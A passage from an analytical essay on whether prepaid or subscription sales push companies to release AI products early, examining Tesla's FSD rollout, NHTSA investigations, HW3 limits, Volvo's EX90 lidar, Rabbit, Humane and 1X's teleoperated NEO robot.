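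The subscriber's claim is smaller too. Someone who subscribes for six months hoping for a driverless car, and then gives up, has paid $594 and received six months of supervised driving. Tesla has probably delivered everything it owed for that money. A subscriber who gives up can cancel, but an upfront buyer has to ask for a refund or go to court.

It is hard to tell how many people pay monthly for FSD. The 1.74 million "active subscriptions" that Tesla reported for the third quarter of 2026 probably include many customers who bought it outright. According to a footnote in Tesla's second-quarter update, the count includes both upfront payments and monthly subscriptions but excludes free trials. The total rose by 640,000 in nine months, from 1.10 million at the end of 2025. If all 640,000 were monthly subscribers paying $99, they would bring in about $760 million a year. This is a rough estimate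 because some of them may have bought the package before Tesla withdrew it, and prices may differ between countries.

Revenue from Full Self-Driving (FSD) subscriptions already affects Tesla's results without any major release. Tesla's gross margin on cars, excluding regulatory credits, rose from 15.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 18.1 percent a year later, and Su Yang reports that Tesla gave growing FSD subscription revenue as one of the reasons. The share of new North American cars that came with a subscription rose from just over 55 percent to more than 75 percent in one quarter, but that share is measured at delivery and does not show how many owners keep paying.

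In the release model, subscriptions raise the cost of waiting because disappointed customers may cancel. If a tenth of the 640,000 subscribers in the rough estimate cancelled, Tesla would lose about $76 million a year. But customers can also cancel because they no longer trust the software, so a serious accident could reduce Tesla's subscription income within weeks. Customers who paid upfront would have no monthly payment to stop. Subscriptions therefore raise *L* as well, and could make a seller either more or less cautious.

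Tesla still has an obligation to customers who bought FSD outright and are waiting for it, and it has not yet recognized all of the revenue it deferred from car sales. But a company that considered only future cash would assign its engineers to the cars whose owners still pay every month.

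## How Tesla's conditions for releasing FSD changed

Since 2020, Tesla has repeatedly changed who may use FSD and how closely the car checks that the driver is watching the road. It has also removed the employees who sat in its own robotaxis to monitor the driving. Most of these changes relaxed a condition, although better software may have justified some of them.

### From a small test group to every buyer

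Tesla first released its city-driving software, called FSD beta, to a small number of customers in 2020, according to The Verge (2022). Most people who had paid for the FSD package had to wait. In 2021 Tesla began using a Safety Score, which rated a customer's driving from 0 to 100, to help decide who got access.

The score fell when a driver braked hard, turned aggressively, followed other cars too closely or set off collision warnings. It also fell when Autopilot shut itself off because the driver had ignored its alerts. Torque News, advising owners on how to raise their scores, said that close following seemed to count only at 50 miles an hour or more. In the formula that Tesla published in 2021, these habits predicted how often a driver would crash, and the prediction set the score:

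score = 115.38 − 22.53 × predicted crashes per million miles

A driver with none of the bad habits had a predicted rate of 0.68 and scored 100. One forced Autopilot shutdown multiplied the rate by about 1.3 and lowered that day's score to about 95.

Tesla lowered the required score over the next year and then dropped it.

| Date | Safety Score required | Drivers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None (small test group) | A small number |
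| October 2021 | 100, then 99 | Unknown |
| Spring 2022 | 98 | Unknown |
| June 2022 | 95, with some exceptions | About 100,000 |
| September 2022 | 80 | About 160,000 |
| November 2022 | None | Any buyer in North America who asked |

The exceptions in June included a driver in Canada who got the software with a score of 93 (Tesla North, *Tesla Keeps Rolling Out FSD Beta, Includes 93 Safety Score*, 2022). From September, drivers needed 100 miles on Autopilot as well as a score of 80 (Cihak, *Tesla is pushing FSD Beta automatically to owners who qualify*). Tesla dropped both rules in November, and ArenaEV quoted an owner who had received the beta with a score of 68.

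The 2021 formula predicts that a driver who scores 80 will crash about 2.3 times as often as one who scores 100, and a driver who scores 68 about three times as often. Tesla later revised the formula, so these ratios are only approximate for 2022. They also describe ordinary driving, and a person who brakes too hard may still be good at supervising software.

The Safety Score measured how people drove, not how well the software worked. At Level 2, the risk depends on how often the software makes a mistake and how often the driver fails to catch it. If the software had improved enough, Tesla could therefore admit worse drivers without raising the risk per mile. Musk gave this kind of reason in September 2022, when he wrote that the latest version "looks good" and that Tesla was extending it to 160,000 owners.

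Tesla did sometimes hold back software that was not ready. In October 2021 it was due to release version 10.3 on a Friday, but it found a fault in left turns at traffic lights and kept drivers on version 10.2 until it fixed the problem that Sunday (InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD V10.3 Is Out For Drivers With Safety Score Of 99*). However, a two-day delay is weak evidence of how good the software had to be before release.

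### The 2023 recall

On January 25, 2023, two months after the wide release, NHTSA told Tesla that it was concerned about how FSD beta drove in four situations, and asked for a recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 362,758 cars, including some that had not yet installed the software. This is more than twice the number of drivers who had access the previous autumn.

The report describes four behaviors:

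- driving through some intersections on a yellow light that was about to change
- stopping too briefly at some stop signs
- responding poorly to some changes in the speed limit
- going straight on from some lanes marked for turning only

Tesla called the circumstances rare and said it knew of no possibly related injuries or deaths. It did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but decided on February 7 to conduct a voluntary recall "out of an abundance of caution". According to Fortune (2023), regulators pressured Tesla into the recall.

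Tesla had found 18 warranty claims, dated from May 2019 to September 12, 2022, that might concern these behaviors. At least some were probably about something else, because the beta did not exist in May 2019. But if any did concern these behaviors, Tesla had some evidence of the problem before it opened the beta to every buyer.

The remedy was an over-the-air update, and owners kept the feature. The car could still go straight from a turn lane in some cases, but Tesla said the software would now treat this as a lane change and use the indicator to warn other drivers.

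The recall shows that Tesla had released software that its regulator considered unsafe in some situations. Tesla still disagreed with NHTSA after the agency explained its concerns, so a company with no prepaid customers might also have released the software.

### Checking that the driver is watching

After Tesla stopped selecting drivers by score, it relied more on the car to keep them attentive. The 2023 recall notice reminded owners to keep their hands on the wheel. In 2024 Tesla began checking attention mainly with a cabin camera, instead of requiring drivers to tug the wheel regularly. The camera can catch a driver who holds the wheel while looking at a phone, but the change also let people supervise with their hands off the wheel, which may slow them when they have to take over.

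In 2024, Tesla also softened the "FSD Degraded" alert, which appeared when the car's cameras could not see well, by changing its color from red to yellow and removing its chime. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated July 2, 2026, NHTSA asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it had studied their effect on safety.

The letter also lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each implies more automation than the system has. In one, an owner using version 14.2.1 asked whether he could text while driving, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". In another, Musk shared a video of a man who made espresso and leaned his seat back while the car drove. A Tesla post offered subscribers a car that "becomes your own @Robotaxi under your supervision" for $99 a month.

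That last offer shows a conflict in selling supervised driving. The system is safe only if customers watch the road, but the subscription is worth more to them the less they have to watch.

### NHTSA's investigations since 2024

NHTSA usually begins a defect investigation with a preliminary evaluation. If its concerns remain, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. It can also audit a company's reporting or its certification of a vehicle. Since October 2024, the agency has opened at least four inquiries into FSD or the vehicles that depend on it.

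| Subject | Opened | Scope | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in poor visibility | October 17, 2024 | About 3.2 million cars; nine crashes, one death | Engineering analysis since March 2026; Tesla's answers due August 12, 2026 |
| Traffic violations | October 7, 2025 | About 2.9 million cars; 58 incidents, 14 crashes, 23 injuries at opening | Preliminary evaluation, still running in September 2026 |
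| Tesla's crash reporting | 2025 | Reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA | Audit, still running in March 2026 |
| Cybercab certification | September 3, 2026 | About 1,000 cars | Audit |

NHTSA is examining whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust has obscured its cameras and warns the driver in time. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) says that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla began work on an update on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

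Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that an engineering analysis typically comes before a recall. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests someone at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the document is not public, and NHTSA says only that it appears relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

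The traffic-violation case is closer to the 2023 recall. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) mostly concerns cars that drove through red lights or into lanes of oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light crashes happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. NHTSA also counted 11 reports of cars going straight from a turn-only lane or turning from a through lane. Going straight from a turn-only lane was one of the four behaviors in the 2023 recall, so complaints about it continued after the update.

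This investigation has moved slowly. Tesla was due to answer NHTSA's questions by January 19, 2026, but the agency extended some deadlines to February 23 after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, 2026). 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), a Chinese overview from September 2, still described the 2.88 million cars as under investigation.

Federal investigations do not always find fault with Tesla. On the same day as its July letter, NHTSA closed a four-year-old investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it found little hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). In June 2026, a Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early reports said the car had been using driver assistance, but federal investigators later said the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which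 suggests the software was not to blame (Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026)).

### Removing the safety monitors in Austin

On January 22, 2026, Tesla began removing the safety monitors from the robotaxis it had launched in Austin in June 2025, but finishing took months. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) cites Ethan McKanna, who runs a website that tracks the service. McKanna said in August that none of the Austin rides the site had recorded in the previous two weeks had a monitor.

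Tesla reported 380,000 miles without monitors in late July and more than a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). That day, it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine whether Tesla certified the car partly by deciding that some federal safety standards did not apply to it.

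*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data through September, 24 of them in cars without monitors. The cars without monitors had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead treats the increase as a sign that the robotaxis are becoming less safe, but they were also driving much more.

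According to the newsletter, the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors by the end of September. Combined with Tesla's July figure, this implies about one crash per 42,000 miles up to late July and one per 108,000 miles in the following two months, so the crash rate seems to have fallen by more than half. This is a rough estimate from a small number of crashes, some of which other drivers may have caused, and it does not show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

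Tesla also still used remote operators after removing the monitor. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the robotaxi, three of them after January 22. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. The newsletter found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, two competing robotaxi companies.

A former manager has accused Tesla of cutting corners in its test operations before the Austin launch. In a federal lawsuit reported in July 2026, Javier Medrano, who oversaw self-driving tests in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects". *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'* (Kenney, 2026) reports his claim that Tesla increased his team from 15 operators to 38 and ran it around the clock in three shifts, with him as the only manager. He says Tesla's own policy allowed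 no more than 15 operators per manager.

At 2:05 a.m. on March 30, 2025, another vehicle sideswiped one of the test cars. Medrano was responsible for the emergency response, but says he was so exhausted that he does not remember the call. Tesla fired him on May 1. He says this was unlawful retaliation for raising safety concerns and is asking for his job back, lost pay and damages. The court scheduled a pretrial conference for November 19, 2026. Kenney reports no reply from Tesla, and these remain allegations.

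If Medrano is right, Tesla expanded its testing faster than it could supervise the tests, less than three months before a launch date Musk had publicly announced. That would be evidence of deadline pressure. Kenney's account of the suit does not connect the staffing to customers who had paid for FSD.

### The dispute over Tesla's safety figures

Tesla says FSD makes driving much safer. After the Austin launch, its chief financial officer reportedly said a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Musk later showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes", which would make it about seven times safer. More recently, Tesla has claimed nine times fewer major collisions. A company that believes these figures has a good reason to release the software to more people.

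In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the claims. In their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), they drew on a Reuters investigation and raised several objections.

The most serious criticism concerns how Tesla defined a crash. Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag, but compared them with national figures for crashes after which a vehicle was towed away. The second group includes many milder crashes. If only half of all tow-away crashes set off an airbag, Tesla's cars would appear twice as safe as other cars even if they crashed just as often. The senators say Tesla could have used federal figures for airbag crashes instead.

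Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes over eight seconds before the collision, NHTSA counts the crash but Tesla does not. A severe crash may destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes could also be missing from its figures.

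Other objections concern the comparison group. The average car on US roads is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer modern safety features. While Tesla required a high Safety Score, it also selected FSD users for careful driving, so those users would probably have crashed less than average even without the software. Today's users may differ from other drivers in age, income or where they live.

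Crash rates also depend on the road. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. If FSD had four crashes per million miles on city streets and one on highways, that shift would raise its overall crash rate by about 9 percent with no change in the software. The mix of roads can therefore make FSD look too safe in a comparison with drivers who use city streets more, and it can make the software appear to get worse when people start using it in harder places.

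Seven of nine former Tesla data labelers told Reuters they would not trust FSD to drive them, according to a summary of the interviews in *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won't ride in it* (Weisberger, 2026). The labelers had reviewed driving videos to help train FSD. Their job was to look at failures, so they know what can go wrong but can't reliably judge how often it does.

NHTSA's public data cannot settle the dispute, because the agency does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Better data on supervised driving would still measure the software together with a human who corrects it, so a low crash rate could mean either that the software is good or that the drivers are alert.

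### Did prepaid customers cause the change?

The November 2022 release is the most likely case of Tesla loosening its release conditions because customers had paid in advance. Musk announced that anyone in North America could have the beta, "assuming you have bought this option" (InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*). Tesla no longer required a qualifying driving score, so a buyer with a score of 68 could now use the software. Musk had promised buyers wide access by the end of the year, and the release allowed Tesla to recognize about $324 million of revenue.

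However, any company would give a paid feature only to people who had paid for it, so limiting the release to buyers doesn't show whether Tesla would have kept the Safety Score for longer if it had owed them nothing. For two years it had kept the software from most buyers, many of whom must have been impatient. This fits the release model, in which a seller can wait if the money is non-refundable and there is no deadline. Something other than the payments themselves must then explain why Tesla stopped waiting in November 2022. The explanation could be Musk's promise for the end of the year, which set a date for an obligation that had none.

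The timing of the other changes is weak evidence about whether the wish to book revenue influenced them. Only the September 2022 expansion came near the end of a quarter. The November release came five weeks before the end of the year, but any date before January would have let Tesla count the revenue in that year's accounts.

Tesla also wanted more drivers so that it could collect driving data. InsideEVs reported in June 2022 that the company hoped to have a million testers by the end of the year. But the need for data does not explain why Tesla chose buyers with low scores over careful drivers who had not bought the package. Tesla could have lent the software to those careful drivers, but that would have made it harder to charge other people $15,000, so it may have wanted both data and sales.

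New customers may have mattered more than old ones. A $15,000 option is easier to sell if it works on the day of purchase than if the buyer must first earn a high score. Tesla would have had this incentive even if it had never sold FSD in advance, so in the release model it belongs to *B*, the ordinary profit from an earlier release, rather than to *c*, the extra cost of an obligation.

The robotaxis are a useful comparison because their passengers pay for each ride and have bought nothing in advance. Tesla removed the human supervisor from these cars first, while people who had paid for FSD years earlier still had to watch the road. Competition and the share price seem to explain this better than advance sales do. Waymo and Zoox already offered driverless rides, and Musk has said, according to Bloomberg News, that autonomy will decide whether Tesla is worth a great deal or "basically zero".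 The comparison is imperfect because a robotaxi works in a limited area with remote help, which makes it easier to release than software for every customer's car.

Tesla's managers may also sincerely believe that FSD saves lives. If the software does cut crashes by 85 percent, each month that a careful company withholds it leads to preventable deaths. Tesla's disagreement with NHTSA in 2023 is consistent with this belief. But money could still influence what the managers believe. A company that has sold a product for years has a reason to choose crash statistics that make the product look ready, and its managers may then believe those statistics.

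Tesla probably softened its alerts and eased its demands on drivers more because of subscriptions than because of the original prepaid purchases, since an owner who finds the warnings annoying can stop paying $99 a month. Tesla may also have changed the "FSD Degraded" alert because it went off too often for no good reason, and drivers tend to ignore such alarms.

On this evidence, advance payments may well have contributed to the November 2022 release, but they do not explain well what Tesla did later. Even for the 2022 release, the public record does not show that they made the company accept more risk.

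Tesla's internal records from that autumn could show whether they did. The most useful would be crash and takeover rates for the 160,000 testers, broken down by Safety Score. If drivers who scored 80 had supervised the software as well as those who scored 99, Tesla had a good safety reason to drop the requirement. If they had done much worse and Tesla knew it, minutes or emails might show whether its managers discussed waiting customers, refund requests, the revenue forecast, training data or Musk's deadline. An earlier plan that set a minimum score for the wide release would be especially revealing, as would the reason given for abandoning it.

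NHTSA has asked for this kind of evidence about the alerts. In its July letter, it asked Tesla for the motive for each change, the internal messages about it and any studies of its effect on drivers. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, so the public may never see them. None of the letter's 24 requests covers Tesla's reasons for dropping the Safety Score.

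## Delivering less than was sold

A company that has sold an AI ability it cannot build may drop the hardest part of the promise, ship a device without its main feature, or have people do the work the AI was supposed to do. It can then treat its obligation as met without releasing anything it considers dangerous. This can be the safest choice for a company that took money too early, but a reduced product sometimes has hazards that the promised one would not.

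### A new name for the same package

In spring 2024 Tesla stopped calling its driving software a "beta" and named it Full Self-Driving (Supervised). People who buy a beta expect a finished version later, but supervised driving software can be finished even if the driver must always watch the road. The new name therefore made it easier for Tesla to say it had delivered what it sold.

It was probably a small gain for safety too, because the name now includes the driver's job. But the name still includes "Full Self-Driving", and Musk's answer about texting at the wheel weakened the message.

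### The limits of HW3

HW3 was originally a remedy for an earlier broken promise. The computers in Tesla's 2016 cars turned out to be too weak for self-driving, so the company replaced them with HW3 at no charge for customers who had bought FSD. Tesla kept fitting HW3 to new cars for years, and its factory near Berlin still used it in the spring of 2024, according to WinFuture's German report *Tesla* (2026).

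By then HW3 was falling behind as well. On an investor call in January 2025, Musk said Tesla would have to replace the computer for HW3 owners who had bought FSD. He expected this to be "painful and difficult", and joked that he was glad not many people had bought the package. In April 2026 he admitted that HW3 could not support unsupervised driving, and Tesla again raised the possibility of a retrofit.

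Tesla then became less specific. On its July call, it gave no timetable or commitment for upgrades, and Musk pointed instead to computers still in development, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), a Turkish report. Before the October call, shareholders voted on which questions they wanted Tesla to answer. The question of when HW3 owners would know whether they could upgrade for free ranked fifth, with the backing of 652,900 shares. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

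At the shareholder meeting on December 3, 2026, an owner asked about HW3's low memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. Musk replied that HW3 has only about an eighth of the effective bandwidth of its successor, AI4, though Tesla had designed it to have a third. He blamed third-party technology in the chip's network controller and said the problem was like a hardware defect. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, adds that he did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem.

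Bandwidth matters because a driving network consists largely of weights, numbers learned in training. The chip needs these weights each time it processes a new set of camera images. As a rough illustration, suppose it must read every weight from memory 30 times a second. The table shows the largest network the chip could then run.

| Computer | Memory bandwidth per chip | Largest network at 30 readings a second |
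|---|---|---|
| HW3, as Tesla announced it in 2019 | 68 GB per second | 2.3 GB |
| HW3, at an eighth of AI4's rate | 28 GB per second | 0.9 GB |
| AI4 | 224 GB per second | 7.5 GB |

Real systems can keep some weights on the chip and run parts of a network less often, so these are not actual limits. But they show why Tesla cannot simply copy its newest software to an older car. On these figures, HW3 has about 40 percent of the bandwidth Tesla advertised, and the shortfall affects every car with the chip.

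The flaw does not fully explain why HW3 owners have no driverless car. AI4 has eight times the effective bandwidth, yet owners of AI4 cars must still supervise them. IT之家 also notes that Tesla used to explain HW3's weakness differently, saying self-driving needed more computing power than the company had expected. Both explanations could be true.

We could better judge Tesla's conduct if we knew when it discovered the flaw. If its engineers found it in 2020, the company kept selling FSD for HW3 cars for years after it had reason to doubt that those cars could ever run it. If they found it this year, Tesla made an expensive mistake but may have believed what it told buyers.

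### FSD v14 Lite

HW3 cars stayed on version 12 of the software for more than a year while Tesla gave newer cars versions 13 and 14. The HW3 cars now run FSD v14 Lite, a cut-down version of 14 that still requires supervision. AI4 cars have started to receive version 15. WinFuture reports that Musk has neither promised version 15 for HW3 nor ruled it out.

It is hard to say how safe v14 Lite is. A smaller network may cope with fewer unusual situations, but the risk also depends on the driver. Suppose the full version makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one in 1,000 of them. There would then be one crash per million miles. If the Lite version makes a mistake every 500 miles and drivers are no more alert, crashes would be twice as common. But people who see the car make mistakes more often may watch it more closely. If they miss only one mistake in 2,000,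 the two versions would be equally safe. (All these numbers are invented.)

Drivers are less likely to adjust in this way if they don't know which version they have, or if they judge it by what they have seen elsewhere. Tesla sells both its HW3 and AI4 systems under the name Full Self-Driving, but a video of an AI4 car crossing a city without help is weak evidence of how an HW3 car will handle the same junctions.

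The older computer, HW3, may also be overheating when it runs v14 Lite, a problem mentioned in a photo caption in Lambert's October report. We can't tell from a caption how many cars are affected, or whether the heat makes the system hand control back to the driver with little warning. NHTSA or Tesla could learn more by comparing how often v14 Lite shuts down in hot and cold weather.

Owners who keep their old cars may also miss later safety improvements. 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese summary of the shareholder meeting, reports Tesla's claim that version 15 handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version. Tesla's past safety figures are a reason to doubt that the improvement is that large. But even if version 15 is only twice as good, the cars that can't run it are missing a large benefit.

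On the other hand, Tesla has not released unsupervised driving for HW3 cars, even though some of their owners paid for it years ago. It instead admitted publicly that the cars could not do it, which exposed it to refund claims. This is among the better evidence that an obligation to deliver does not always lower the safety threshold. The obligation may still have influenced the smaller release, because a carmaker that owed these owners nothing might not have built a special version for a seven-year-old computer. But Tesla also wants HW3 owners to pay for monthly subscriptions, so it had another reason to keep improving their software.

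### What Tesla offered HW3 owners

About 4 million cars have HW3. At the December meeting Musk said that owners who had bought FSD would be able to move it to a new Tesla and get a discount on that car. He did not say how large the discount would be or when it would start. The reports differ on whether owners will get both. WinFuture describes a free transfer and a discount, while *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) describes one or the other. *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (Hale, 2026) points out that Tesla had said on its website that the transfer program had ended on March 31.

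Tesla did not announce a retrofit at the meeting, and Schock considers the one from April practically ruled out. Tesla has also reportedly canceled AI4.5, the computer that seemed most suitable for older cars, because of its own memory bandwidth problems. Musk mentioned the next two generations, AI5 and AI6, only as possible upgrades for newer cars. Both reportedly use so much power currently that they could reduce a car's range.

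Most HW3 owners would get nothing from the offer. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 of them, or 7.5 percent, bought FSD. The other 3.7 million did not, but Tesla had also told them that their cars had the hardware for it, and some may have paid more for their cars because of that.

Transferring FSD to a new Tesla would save its owner $1,188 a year compared with subscribing at $99 a month. But the owner has to buy the new car, which also can't yet drive without supervision. Someone who can't afford one, or no longer wants a Tesla, gets no compensation for FSD, which cost up to $15,000.

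The offer is also much cheaper for Tesla than a retrofit. If a new computer and its installation cost $2,000 per car (an invented figure), upgrading 300,000 cars would cost $600 million, most of Tesla's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026. With a transfer, Tesla gives up subscription fees it might have collected from those customers, but it sells them a car. Tesla would be using an unmet obligation to win new orders. Many owners do not accept this as a settlement, and more than 9,500 people from 42 countries have joined a Dutch-based group that is preparing legal action.

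Replacing the cars would be safer than leaving them on the road with v14 Lite, since a new Tesla can run the latest software. But a trade-in does not take the old car off the road. Tesla or a dealer will probably sell it to someone else, who may subscribe to FSD and know less about HW3 than the first owner did.

### Volvo's lidar

Volvo Cars also sold a car, the electric EX90 SUV, with equipment for a future ability. When it presented the car in November 2022, it said the EX90 would have the hardware to drive unsupervised later. The main piece was a lidar from the US company Luminar, mounted above the windshield. A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works in the dark and does not depend on recognizing an object in a camera image.

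Customers began receiving the EX90 in 2024, but the lidar did not yet help with the driving. In late 2025 Volvo dropped the lidar from the 2026 model. It blamed Luminar, the lidar supplier, for failing to meet its contract, and wanted to reduce its supply risk. Luminar filed for bankruptcy protection that December. Early buyers therefore had a roof sensor for an ability that Volvo no longer equipped its new cars to provide.

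Volvo had a smaller obligation than Tesla because it did not charge separately for self-driving. Buyers paid for the lidar as part of the price of the car, so they could not easily say how much they had spent on the missing ability. This may have made it easier for Volvo to give up the plan. But in 2025 it did offer existing EX90 owners a more powerful central computer for free, as HW3 owners have been asking Tesla to do.

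Leaving unsupervised driving out of the EX90 kept a person at the wheel, but it did not necessarily make the car safer. Volvo had also meant to use the lidar to help human drivers avoid collisions, and in 2022 it estimated that this could prevent up to 20 percent of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. A company's own forecast for an unfinished system is weak evidence. If it was even partly right, though, the reduced product lost a safety feature as well as the convenience of driverless travel.

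### AI gadgets that shipped without their main feature

Cars are useful without self-driving, so a carmaker can deliver most of what the buyer paid for immediately. When people buy a gadget for its AI, less of its value remains if the AI falls short. Two small companies, Rabbit and Humane, learned this in April 2024, when each began delivering a long-awaited device to customers.

Rabbit introduced the R1, a $199 pocket device, in January 2024. The company said the R1 used a "large action model", an AI system that could operate apps for its owner, for example to order a taxi or plan a trip. Rabbit also promised a teach mode, which would let the R1 repeat a task on a website after its owner showed it how. The first 10,000 units sold out in a day, and orders later reached about 100,000, worth nearly $20 million.

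When the R1 arrived, it could answer questions and describe images from its camera, but it worked with only four outside services: Uber, DoorDash, Spotify and the image generator Midjourney. Reviewers found even these unreliable. Teach mode was missing, and Rabbit did not release a test version until November 2024. The company kept updating the device and released a redesigned operating system in September 2025, but by then many people could do the same things with an AI app on their phone.

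Humane's AI Pin was more ambitious and much more expensive, at $699 plus $24 a month. It was a badge with a camera and microphone that projected text onto the wearer's palm, and Humane hoped it would let people leave their phones at home. Humane had aimed to sell 100,000 in the first year, but *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that it had received about 10,000 orders by early April. Reviewers complained of slow or wrong answers, overheating, and the lack of basic functions such as a timer. *The Verge* later reported that between May and August, customers returned more Pins than they bought.

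In February 2025 Humane agreed to sell most of its assets to HP for $116 million. Ten days after the announcement, Humane switched off the servers the Pin depended on, and the device lost nearly all its functions. Only customers whose Pins had shipped in roughly the previous 90 days could get a refund. The other customers lost even the reduced product Humane had delivered.

Both companies kept fairly close to their announced dates, as the release model predicts when *c*, the extra cost of delay, is high and *L*, the seller's own loss from a serious failure, seems low. A young hardware company with thousands of waiting customers may run out of money or lose its orders if it waits. But a bad answer from its gadget will usually annoy one person rather than injure a stranger, so the company can add what is missing in later updates.

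Leaving out the main feature also made the R1 less risky in one respect. An AI that can act in any app can spend the owner's money or send messages the owner did not intend, but the R1 worked with only four services, so it had few chances to do either. The Pin's missing functions probably did little harm either, unless wearers trusted it for something important. The Pin gave answers aloud without showing its sources, so wrong answers were harder to notice than on a phone.

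The clearer safety problems had little to do with the AI's abilities. In June 2024 Humane told customers to stop using the Pin's charging case because its battery could catch fire, and that October it recalled about 10,500 cases. Also in June 2024, a group of independent developers said Rabbit had left secret access keys in its code. One of these keys would have let outsiders read the answers R1 devices had spoken to their owners. Rabbit canceled the keys and said it knew of no leak of customer data.

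These faults may have had causes other than a rush to deliver. Rabbit's mistake is common among young software companies, and Humane said its problem came from a supplier's battery cells. Larger companies with plenty of time have recalled batteries too. Connecting either fault to advance payments would require evidence that the company shortened or skipped a check to ship on time.

### A home robot with human operators

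A company can also deliver the promised result without the promised AI, by having a person do the work. On October 28, 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for housework. Early buyers pay $20,000 and get priority delivery in 2026, while a subscription costs $499 a month and starts later. Both options require a $200 deposit, which 1X's order page, *NEO*, describes as fully refundable.

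*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement for NEO, says the robot folds laundry, organizes shelves and tidies rooms. Its list of what NEO does "from the first day" is shorter and easier: opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. For any chore NEO does not know, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely. The order page gives laundry as its example of a task for an Expert.

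The company's wording makes the Expert's part sound small. The announcement says the Expert will "guide" the robot, and the order page says the Expert can "remotely supervise its actions". In practice the Expert may do the whole job. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* says operators were to carry out most tasks at launch, and that *The Wall Street Journal* saw no autonomous actions when it tried the robot. A year later, Компьютерра's Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (October 25, 2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

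1X has not hidden its operators, whereas US regulators accused Presto and Nate of concealing how much human workers did for their supposedly automated services. A NEO buyer can find out about the Experts before paying, but it is harder to learn how often the robot will need one. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* notes that the company had not specified which functions would work without human help when deliveries began.

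In July 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) expected those deliveries to reach American homes at the end of 2026, very late in the promised year, with operators controlling NEO at first. According to 1X's *NEO Factory*, the company has started what it calls full-scale production in Hayward, California, where more than 200 people work. In early December, it was still unclear how many private buyers had received a robot.

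The $200 deposit is only 1 percent of the NEO's $20,000 price, so most of the payment seems to depend on 1X having a robot to ship. A customer who dislikes the finished product can withdraw cheaply. These terms protect buyers better than Tesla's did. They also give 1X a strong reason to ship something in 2026, and by using human operators, it can do so before the AI is ready.

### Strangers in the home

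Using people this way should make some accidents less likely. A person who sees a toddler near an open dishwasher will probably understand the danger better than a new AI system. 1X also does not have to lower its safety threshold for autonomy to meet a delivery date, because people can do a chore through the robot until the robot has learned to do it well alone.

But an operator sees the room only through the robot's cameras, and the connection may be slow or fail while the robot is carrying something. 1X says NEO can lift more than 150 pounds, though the company gave it a soft body and gentle, tendon-driven movements to protect people nearby. In the *Journal*'s test, the robot was slow and prone to errors. The reporter saw it do nothing autonomously, so a person seems to have been in control when the errors happened.

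The bigger change is to privacy. A robot that worked alone could, in principle, process its video inside the house, but an operator has to see the kitchen or bedroom to work there. New Atlas reports that early buyers must also let 1X collect many kinds of data through the robot to improve its abilities. Customers who pay $20,000 are therefore helping to produce the training data for the ability the robot lacks.

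1X has announced several protections:

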